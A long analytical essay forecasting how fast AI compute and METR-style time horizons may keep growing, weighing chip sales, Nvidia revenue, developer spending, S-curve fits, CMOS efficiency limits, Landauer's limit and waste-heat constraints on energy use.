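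*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that the recent faster growth in time horizons won't last. It attributes that growth, about tenfold a year, to developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, it can grow only as fast as compute does. The post therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, with models keeping the roughly tenfold lead they had gained. One reader noted that the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its older slope after OpenAI's o3. The ECI has not slowed in the same way, and its record in November was above the trend.

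OpenAI's planned compute spending has also grown. The forecast took its projections from a September 2025 news report with a headline figure of $350 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion. By July, it projected $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, while an investor presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

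Larger spending totals push the slowdown later or make it milder, but by less than the headlines suggest. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts from this year's $50 billion, spending must grow about 65% a year. With computation per dollar improving 49% a year, compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. It previously grew 3- to 4-fold a year, so under the proportional rule the horizon grows at roughly 70% of its old pace, or about 60% for the $600 billion target. These are averages, and if OpenAI's spending rises mostly in the early years, growth will be slower at the end of the decade. The totals probably also include compute for serving customers, which the original forecast excludes.

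The assumption that software progress won't run away looks less safe than it did in 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress there is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of reaching that speedup by November 2026 was less than 4%. The group now expects AI systems to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

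If that happens, a forecast based on OpenAI's spending in 2029 is irrelevant. But the group says METR's assessment is the largest single reason for its new dates, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, so the assessment is only weak evidence that runaway progress is possible on fixed hardware.

### Fitting waves of technology instead

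*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) first fits the same METR data with a single S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. It uses the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, falls on June 6, 2025.

They also fitted a model with two waves of technology:

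horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

The projection treats capability as the product of two parts, base and reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. Base capability is what a model can do without reasoning at length. The base curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Because the curves are multiplied, a new one can keep total growth looking exponential while an older one levels off. The projection stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough starts a third curve.

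The two papers disagree about why progress would slow. A developer could restore the old pace with more compute alone if Whitfill and his co-authors are right, but would also need a new technology if Ge and colleagues are right.

The S-curves fit the data better, but the method of comparison favors them. In Ge and colleagues' analysis, the single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two waves and 340 for METR's exponential. They measured error in minutes, so a small percentage miss on the newest models outweighs a huge percentage miss on GPT-2. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where equal percentage misses count equally. The S-curves also have more adjustable constants, and nobody tested any of the curves on models outside the data. METR had already rejected S-curves because, before any slowdown is visible, tiny changes in the data can produce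 wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

Later models provide a test of the single S-curve. A simple S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it, at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks. METR published that result in December 2025, before the paper appeared. For Opus 4.6, even the low end of the interval is above the ceiling.

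The two-wave model is harder to test because its projection diverges from METR's only after the point where METR's measurements became unreliable. Under the model, the reasoning wave can at most double after June 2026, and most of the base wave should be over by then. The best ECI score rose from 162 in June to 174 in November, which is more than two doublings at 5 points per doubling. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, although the conversion is uncertain at such high scores.

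A defender of the model could reply that a third wave has begun, perhaps from AI's own contributions to research. Ge and colleagues allowed for this by presenting the model as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. But if new waves can begin, the model predicts a plateau only when breakthroughs stop, and it gives no way to know when that will be. It remains useful as a warning that a straight line on METR's chart may combine several technologies, each of which could stop producing gains.

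### A forecast from start to finish

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours, and the question is when AI will reach 167 hours.

1. The increase is a factor of 21, or 4.4 doublings.
2. At seven months per doubling, it takes 31 months, or 2.6 years.
3. If compute growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, the proportional rule stretches each doubling to 28 months, and the whole increase takes 10.2 years.

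A quarter is also about how far growth falls in Nesov's projection to 2050.

In the earlier example of a freeze, capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year, and then the amount added each year stops rising, so growth becomes linear. At the old pace, compute would have grown 21-fold in 2.6 years. Under the freeze, each year adds 70% of the capacity at the start of the freeze, so the same increase takes 29 years.

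That last figure is too pessimistic because the proportional rule assumes that algorithmic progress drops to its new, slower pace as soon as compute growth slows. Whitfill and his co-authors defend this assumption because the adjustment takes only months when compute grows fast. But the adjustment time is inversely proportional to the growth rate of compute. With λ between 0.5 and 1, half of the adjustment takes 7 to 14 months when compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and two to five years if growth falls to a quarter of that rate.

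Under linear growth, the adjustment never finishes. A company whose compute rises by a fixed amount each year can still run more experiments every year, and it keeps finding improvements. The proportional rule depends only on the percentage increase in experiments, which shrinks over time, so it implies that research is almost finished.

For the AI Futures Project's analysis of a tenfold cut, the table compares the shortcut with the full research law, which also lets software adjust gradually. The comparison assumes that compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold a year. The ranges are for λ from 0.5 to 1.

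| Path of compute | 7-month doubling, shortcut | 7-month doubling, full law | 131-day doubling, shortcut | 131-day doubling, full law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old growth continues | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Growth falls to a quarter | 10.2 | 6.6–8.0 | 6.3 | 3.5–4.3 |
| Compute grows linearly | 29 | 6.9–9.9 | 7.9 | 3.1–3.8 |

*(Years for the horizon to rise from 8 to 167 hours)*

By its own equations, the paper's date of 2033 is therefore probably somewhat late. But the paper also leaves out the time between buying chips and releasing a model trained on them, which would make the date later. A weakness of the full law is that it assumes ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate for years after conditions have changed.

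The columns for a 131-day doubling time assume that faster progress depends on compute in the same proportion as before. If the extra speed doesn't depend on compute, the slowdown delays progress less. The horizon would lose three quarters of the old 1.7 doublings a year but keep the additional 1.1. Even with the shortcut, it would reach 167 hours in 2.9 years instead of 6.3. If the extra speed was a temporary effect of reinforcement learning, the columns for a 7-month doubling time are the better guide from now on.

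All these dates are for tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to score. Naam compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. For the same models at 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some real requests are vague or impossible, which shortens the measured horizon at 80% reliability, so the true gap in ability may be smaller.

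A 33-fold gap is five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and the horizon kept doubling at its current rate, AI would reach a given horizon on everyday research work 1.8 years after reaching it on METR's tasks. If compute growth fell to a quarter of its current rate and horizon growth slowed in proportion, the lag would be about seven years.

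## Checking whether the slowdown has begun

By late 2026, growth in global AI computing power had slowed since its 2023 surge but had not become linear. The computing power of newly sold chips was still growing about 2.5-fold a year, and spending on chips was speeding up. These figures are easy to misread in either direction because linear and exponential growth look much alike over a year or two.

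### Look at the additions, not the total

The number of chips added each quarter reflects recent change much sooner than the total stock, which includes everything sold in earlier years. If the total grows exponentially, the additions grow at the same percentage rate, and if it grows linearly, they stay constant. Between these two cases, the additions rise by a fixed amount each quarter and the total grows roughly with the square of time.

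Nvidia's sales in 2023 and 2024 followed the in-between pattern. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's different chips.

| Quarter | Total sold since early 2022 | Sold in the quarter | Rise from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 361 | 92 | 15 |
| Q2 2023 | 572 | 212 | 120 |
| Q3 2023 | 915 | 343 | 131 |
| Q4 2023 | 1,365 | 450 | 107 |
| Q1 2024 | 1,936 | 571 | 122 |
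| Q2 2024 | 2,618 | 682 | 111 |
| Q3 2024 | 3,451 | 832 | 150 |

*(Thousands of H100-equivalents)*

From the second quarter of 2023, sales rose by roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents each quarter. Year-on-year growth slowed, with sales at 6.2 times their level of a year earlier in the first quarter of 2024, 3.2 times in the second and 2.4 times in the third. The total grew 3.8-fold in the last year of the table, which looks like fast exponential growth even though quarterly sales were rising roughly linearly.

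Extending that straight line would have given a wrong forecast within about a year. It would have put Nvidia's sales at about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's totals imply that all chipmakers sold about 4 million in that quarter, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's stock. If its share of new sales was similar, it sold about 2.4 million, close to what steady growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced. During the straight stretch, Nvidia was mostly selling more of the same generation of chip. The Blackwell generation then raised the computing power of each chip sold.

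A forecaster could detect a sudden halt in sales growth within half a year, but would need at least a year to detect a switch to linear growth. Quarterly sales that grow 2.5-fold a year rise by 26% each quarter. If they suddenly stopped rising, they would be 37% below that trend after two quarters. If they instead kept rising by the same amount each quarter, they would be only 4% below it after two quarters and 19% below after four. Epoch AI's 90% range for a typical quarter of H100 sales runs from 15% below its best estimate to 18% above, so the 4% shortfall would be within the margin of error, while the other two would be outside it.

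### Chip sales in 2026

The fall in growth from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024 mostly reflects the end of a one-off surge, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since then. This further slowing is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. In November, Nvidia announced that it had shipped its first Rubin systems.

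Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge. Buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If quarterly sales, which were then 4 million, keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach about 49 million at the end of 2026. That is growth of about 2.5-fold, so the total's growth has already lost most of the extra speed it gained from 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, it is about a quarter slower than the 2022–2025 average.

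A single chipmaker can distort one quarter's figures. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by only 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips. On the 2.5-fold trend, world sales would have risen by about 1.6 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and Broadcom's increase of about 1 million could account for more than half of that.

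Nvidia's data center revenue is growing faster. It reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Nvidia reported 66% growth for the same quarter of 2025. Revenue can also rise because chips cost more, so this is better evidence about spending than about compute.

Nvidia expects its revenue growth to slow next quarter and then become much faster. It forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter, up 12% from the quarter just ended, when revenue grew by 20%. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the coming quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only 4%. But the forecast assumes no sales of data center computing chips to China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue to grow by about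 75% in the financial year that begins in early 2027.

Even if Nvidia meets that target exactly, the annual figure will not show whether its growth is exponential. After a correction for the extra week, Nvidia could reach the target by raising quarterly revenue 18% each quarter or by adding $26 billion each quarter. By the end of the financial year, quarterly revenue would be only 4% higher with exponential growth than with linear growth. If both patterns continued for another year, the gap would be 38%.

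### Why training compute grows faster than the chip supply

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It can outgrow the world's stock of chips only if each record-setting run uses a larger share of them or uses them for longer, and both have happened. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Training runs lengthened 1.53-fold a year over a longer period. Multiplying the two rates gives about fivefold growth a year, though they cover different periods.

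This suggests that growth in training compute will slow in two steps even if chip sales keep their present pace. When training runs stop getting longer, perhaps in 2027, growth will fall to about 3.3-fold a year, three quarters of the old pace measured in orders of magnitude. When the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their training compute will grow only as fast as the total stock of chips, which is 2.5-fold a year, or 57% of the old pace. Developers could delay the first step by spreading runs over several sites.

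The second step could come before 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic had up to a fifth of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they keep quadrupling their compute each year while the total grows 2.5-fold, they will have 80% of it in three years. The earlier estimate of five years assumed the total would keep tripling. If they only triple their compute each year, with the total still growing 2.5-fold, they will need nearly eight years to reach 80%.

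Recent spending fits either assumption. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is about tripling each year.

Anthropic's quarterly spending figures for 2026 are too short a series to interpret. It reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, and the third figure in the series is $10 billion. The quarterly increase grew from about $3 billion to $4 billion, but the growth factor fell from 2 to 1.7. A single contract could also account for more than half of the rise since the first quarter. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, the rate that would produce that share, to rent xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The deal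 moved chips from one developer to another without adding to the world's stock. Rental prices for chips had also risen by about 30% by May, so some of the extra money bought no extra compute.

Training compute is the hardest of these quantities to check. Epoch AI has limited data on the training runs of closed models after early 2025, so growth could have slowed since then without showing up in the fivefold trend. Spending and data center size are better evidence for 2026, and neither is growing more slowly than before.

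### Why the same arithmetic now supports more agents

For some kinds of work, counting operations can also make hardware progress look slower than it is. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much work the world's chips can do when they run AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

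The difference comes from memory and the links between chips, which Li's index includes alongside arithmetic speed. To produce each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters and stored results from the earlier text. Its arithmetic units are often idle until this data arrives, so with faster memory, a chip with the same peak speed can produce more tokens.

Agents make this problem worse. When an agent reads a file or searches the web, the result adds to the text it has to keep track of, while its own replies are often only a few hundred tokens long. Each turn's input then starts with the same earlier text. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, explains that performance on such work depends heavily on how well a system stores and reuses what it has already processed. SemiAnalysis reports that long tasks of this kind now dominate the work of running AI models.

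In Artificial Analysis's test, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's new Blackwell Ultra chips ran roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, Forkast reports. Some of that gain comes from software, because the test allows shortcuts that operators use in practice.

These improvements also help training, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. They would soften a slowdown in raw compute for a few years, but they can't replace growth in arithmetic speed indefinitely, because arithmetic becomes the limit again once memory no longer is.

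### Earlier claims that the slowdown had arrived

In 2022, CSET warned that the slowdown in compute growth "may have already begun" because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET considered it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth.

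CSET noted that a model from 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, which works out to 5.3-fold growth a year. Growth since then has been almost as fast. CSET had identified real obstacles, but developers spent far more to overcome them than it expected. It also expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms. Algorithms did improve, but compute kept growing too.

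When Epoch AI updated its figures in 2024, it also found signs of a slowdown but still concluded that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

GPT-5 prompted another round of claims in 2025 that the slowdown had begun. Each earlier GPT model had used far more pretraining compute than the one before, but OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, gives the reasons. Continuing the pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, and Josh You estimates that a run of that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips for customers and experiments. Training models to reason also offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost.

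Meanwhile, OpenAI's total compute grew quickly, from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's estimates. So a developer's total compute can quadruple while the compute used to pretrain one model shrinks, as happened with GPT-5. You's forecast was that no new pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Developers now have the hardware for one, since Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about ten days at 40% of peak speed, but there is too little public data to tell whether anyone has done it.

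*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Ege Erdil, 2025) based its argument on Nvidia's revenue, which had grown linearly since early 2023. Quarterly revenue was rising by about $5 billion each quarter, or $20 billion at an annual rate. That was a fair description of the data available to Erdil, and it matches the straight line in chip sales above. Extending that trend from about $35 billion in the quarter ending in October 2024 gives $75 billion two years later. Nvidia's actual revenue was $115.8 billion, 54% more.

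Erdil thought the straight-line forecast was too pessimistic and preferred one in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. So far the growth rate has risen, from 62% in the year to October 2025 to 103% in the following year. His broader claim is that AI industry revenue is unlikely to keep doubling every year for eight years, and more than six of those years remain.

Even if revenue had kept growing linearly, compute would have grown faster than linearly, because revenue pays for additions to the stock of computing power, and those additions would still have been rising.

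Forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of these forecasts against what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of the year, and models reached it in April. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

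Todd attributes his early underestimates partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may instead be too high.

Epoch AI looked at predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly close to the result. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

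This record is a good reason not to announce a slowdown after a few weak quarters, but it is much weaker evidence that compute can keep multiplying. In 2022, budgets were small enough to grow many times over. The largest cloud companies now spend about 0.8% of world output, so their spending couldn't grow much more than 100-fold even if it took up all of that output.

### Signs of a real shift

The thresholds in the table follow from the growth rates above. They are rules of thumb, and each can give a false alarm.

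| What to watch | Threshold | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold by all makers | Growth below 1.5-fold a year for four quarters in a row | A lull before a new chip generation |
| Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue | A rise of $56 billion or less in the year to October 2027 | Export rules, or customers switching to other makers' chips |
| Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers | Two quarterly falls in a row | Suppliers delivering large orders placed earlier |
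| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute | Growth no faster than the world total, now about 2.5-fold a year | A large data center opening late |
| Largest known training run | Below 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2027 | Secrecy, or developers favoring smaller models, as with GPT-5 |
| Rental price of a given chip | A fall of more than a third in a year | A new generation making old chips less useful |

If spending on chips stayed level, the computing power sold would grow 1.5-fold a year at the current rate of improvement in price-performance. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose by $56 billion in the year to October 2026. If it rose by another $56 billion the following year, growth would be linear, and the rate for that year would be 52%. Nvidia's supply commitments should change before its sales do, and they rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter.

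The threshold for training runs is based on Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. By mid-2027, the record would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grew fivefold each year, or about 3 × 10²⁷ if it grew 2.5-fold each year.

If chip sales slow, rental prices can help explain why. If rents rise as sales slow, the cause is probably limited chip production or power supply. In June, Bogaart and colleagues reported an estimate that the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, so a shortage is the more likely cause at first. If rents fall faster than the arrival of newer chips would explain, demand is probably weakening, and budgets may soon shrink too.

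Capability scores would show a slowdown late. If growth in compute halved and nothing made up for it, the ECI would fall behind its trend by 3 to 7 points a year, according to the two estimates given earlier. In November, its prediction interval extended 4 points below the trend line, so scores that started exactly on the line would take seven to sixteen months to drop below the interval.

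## Comparing economic ceilings with physical limits

Limits on money, factories and power plants will probably slow the growth of compute around 2030. Physics allows about ten more orders of magnitude, which would take decades at best to reach once growth has slowed. Physical limits could matter first if one of them is much nearer than the ultimate limits, or if the economy grows far faster than it ever has.

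### How much physical room is left

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a low-precision operation erases about ten bits, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so efficiency could improve by roughly six orders of magnitude before reaching that ceiling.

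AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also multiply the world's energy supply by about 3,000. Together these would increase the power available to AI by about five orders of magnitude, and collecting all of the Sun's output would add nine more.

Compute on Earth, then, could grow by about eleven orders of magnitude from Forethought's starting point. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centers in 2025, the 49 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 would draw about 55 GW, nearly 2% of the world's electricity. That is close to ten times the share Forethought started from, so about ten orders of magnitude remain.

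This figure could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude or two. Engineers may never get close to Landauer's limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that modern logic gates use 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the minimum energy, and says each further tenfold improvement is harder than the last. On the other hand, the limit applies only to operations that erase information, which reversible computing would avoid. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes superconducting circuits that used less energy than Landauer's minimum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, but apparently could not be scaled up.

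### How the economic ceiling moves the physical date

Compute takes 14 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude if it grows fivefold a year, the recent rate for training runs. It takes 25 years at 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the world's total compute is now growing, and 68 years at 1.4-fold. If growth is linear and each year adds 80% of the starting amount, it takes about 12 billion years.

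An error in the physical estimate matters much less than an error in the growth rate. A tenfold change in the estimate moves the date the limit is reached by 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth and by 7 years at 1.4-fold annual growth. Using the Sun's entire energy output would add only 13 years at the faster rate and 62 at the slower one.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for T more years, until it meets an economic ceiling, and 1.4-fold a year after that. The time until it reaches the physical limit is

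years = T + (10 − 0.70 × T) / 0.146

The table starts from the end of 2026. Its last column assumes that each year after the ceiling adds as much compute as the last year of fast growth did.

| Fivefold growth ends | Physical limit, if compute then grows 1.4× a year | Further wait, if compute then grows linearly |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2087 | 500 million years |
| End of 2030 | 2080 | 20 million years |
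| End of 2035 | 2061 | 6,400 years |
| Never | 2041 | – |

For each year that developers postpone the economic ceiling, they reach the physical limit nearly four years sooner. The date they reach it therefore depends mostly on money, power and factories.

### Why spending runs out first

Forecasters disagree about whether AI spending could reach 1% or 25% of world output, but in either case growth in compute would hit the economic limit before the physical one. The nine largest cloud companies already spend about 0.8% of world output. If each dollar buys 49% more computation each year, their spending has to grow by 68% a year to keep total compute growing 2.5-fold. At that rate, it would equal world output in about ten years, when compute would still be 15 years from the physical limit. Reaching that limit would require annual spending of more than 3,000 times current world output.

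Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses energy estimates that also suggest economic limits would bind before physical ones. He estimates that a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 83 gigawatt-hours. If runs grew 3.5-fold a year and chips became no more efficient, a single run in 2035 would use about 6,700 TWh, a quarter of the electricity the world now generates in a year. Such a run is physically possible, but at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $580 billion, and the run would first require new power plants.

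All of this follows arithmetically if the world economy grows at roughly its usual pace and no physical limit stops compute growth sooner, but people dispute both conditions.

### When present chip technology runs out

Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, which lose energy whenever transistors switch and wires charge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated how efficient these circuits can become. It drew many random combinations of values from plausible ranges for the energy per switch, the number of switches per operation (30 to 3,000), the length of the wires and the voltage.

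The central estimate of the limit on chip efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, which is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for precision. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips will reach the central estimate in about 2038, or between 2033 and 2043 across the wider range.

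The same limit eventually stops computation from getting cheaper. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free, a dollar would buy eleven times as much computation. If they also became 207 times as energy-efficient, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much, provided electricity prices stay flat. If price-performance improved by 40% a year, it would reach that maximum around 2046. Chips will never be free, so the actual maximum is lower and would be reached sooner.

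This is a serious problem for long forecasts such as Nesov's path to 2050, which needs price-performance to keep improving by 40% a year throughout. If that improvement stops in the early 2040s and budgets are level by then, compute will grow linearly regardless of how much room remains below the physical limits. But the limit of CMOS still comes after an economic ceiling around 2030, probably by about a decade. Faster spending would not bring the CMOS limit much closer, because its date depends on how quickly engineers improve the chips. If a fall in chip sales cut research budgets, the limit would arrive later.

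Recent chips give only weak evidence that the limit is near. Sharma calculates that Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips deliver no more peak operations per joule than the Blackwell generation before them, because each chip draws about twice the power. That comparison uses manufacturers' peak figures, and Rubin's faster memory and links should make it more efficient in real use.

Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes reversible and analog computing, optical links, and designs that compute inside the memory. Engineers have overcome limits that looked firm before. Markov notes that, by the usual formula for the sharpness of a lens, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers should not have been able to print chip features smaller than about 69 nanometers. Manufacturers corrected for the blur in advance and used the same light for several generations of much finer chips. So about 2038 is a reasonable date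 for the end of easy gains from CMOS. A new technology may follow, but forecasters should not count on it arriving by then.

### Whether fast growth could break through the ceiling

The order in which we reach the economic and physical limits could also change if AI made the economy grow so fast that spending never reached its ceiling. Some researchers think full automation would nearly remove that ceiling.

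*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses American data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. It estimates that if robots and AI did all the work, and all output went into building more factories and robots, the economy could double in about a year with present production methods. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take around two years. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate a doubling time of about a year for robots. One of their methods starts from the fact that American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. They then assume that AI would run the factories better.

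If the economy doubled every year and price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, a fixed share of output could buy three times as much compute each year as the year before. Compute would then contribute about 90% as much to progress as it did from 2022 to 2025. If the economy doubled every two years instead, the figure would be about 60%.

These calculations assume that machines can already do nearly all physical work. They describe an economy made up mostly of heavy industry, and the first essay estimates that the United States would need several years to convert to one. A reader commented on that essay that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital involved, and that builders can start more factories at once to make up for long lead times. That reply works better for the economy as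 a whole than for compute, which needs the fabs and lithography machines that are slowest to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that automated research would improve AI very quickly, but doubts that a lack of brilliant workers is the main constraint on physical technology.

Timing is an even harder problem, because if investors reach their limit before this growth begins, the slowdown in compute delays the AI that was supposed to prevent that slowdown.

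If the economy did take off, physical limits would no longer be remote. Davidson and Hadshar see room for world energy use to grow by three to four orders of magnitude. If energy use rose in step with the economy, it would reach that limit in 26 to 35 years at 30% annual growth, and in 10 to 13 years if the economy doubled every year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block such growth this century because they are so far away. That argument is convincing about whether the growth could start but less so about how long it could last, since an economy can double every year for only a decade or so before it needs more energy than Earth can supply.

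The energy system also limits how fast such an economy can grow. A solar panel has to generate as much energy as its manufacture used before it has supplied enough to make another panel. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that an economy running on such panels cannot grow faster than this delay allows, even if nothing else limits its growth.

### Waste heat and land

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for how much this warms a planet:

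warming = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

T is the average surface temperature, 288 kelvin for Earth. Q is the heat released per square meter, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square meter) and A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. Human energy use now releases 0.04 watts per square meter, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The formula leaves out the far larger greenhouse effect of burning fuel.

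| Warming from waste heat alone | Energy use, compared with now | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 80× | added to greenhouse warming |
| 6 °C | 500× | collapse of biodiversity worldwide |
| 42 °C | 4,300× | loss of the oceans' water over time |

Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in energy from Earth-based solar power is well past the second of these thresholds. It amounts to about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Even perfectly efficient panels would have to cover more than the Earth's land area.

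Solar power heats the planet less than fuel or fusion, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A perfectly black and efficient panel adds only the heat from the 30% of sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Even with such panels, the formula gives about 10 °C of warming at Forethought's maximum. Panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity would lose the advantage, since each watt of electricity would add about 1.2 watts of heat.

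If people stopped increasing energy use at 80 to 500 times the present level, the physical room for growth would shrink by 0.8 to 1.6 orders of magnitude. With compute growing 1.4-fold a year, the physical limit would then arrive 5 to 11 years sooner, in the 2070s instead of 2080 if the economic ceiling comes at the end of 2030. Waste heat and land constrain growth before the ultimate physical limits do, but decades after spending does. They would be the first real ceiling only in the fast-growth scenario, where energy use that doubled every year would pass the 1 °C mark in just over six years and the 6 °C mark in nine, unless the new industry moved into space.

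*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives a more alarming date. It calculates the time to any limit as t = k / r, where r is the growth rate of energy demand and k is the natural logarithm of the factor by which demand can still grow. For waste heat, the paper sets the limit at 100 °C, the boiling point of water, which makes k about 10. If energy demand grew at AI's recent rate of 15% a year, the planet would reach that temperature in 67 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) repeats this figure.

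The formula is sound, and the blog post is right that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it boiled. But the calculation applies AI's growth rate to the whole world's energy use. Data centers used about 1.5 exajoules of electricity in 2024, while the world used 633 exajoules of energy in total. If data centers' use grew 15% a year, it would take another 40 years to reach the 633 exajoules at which the calculation starts.

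### What the whole physical range would add

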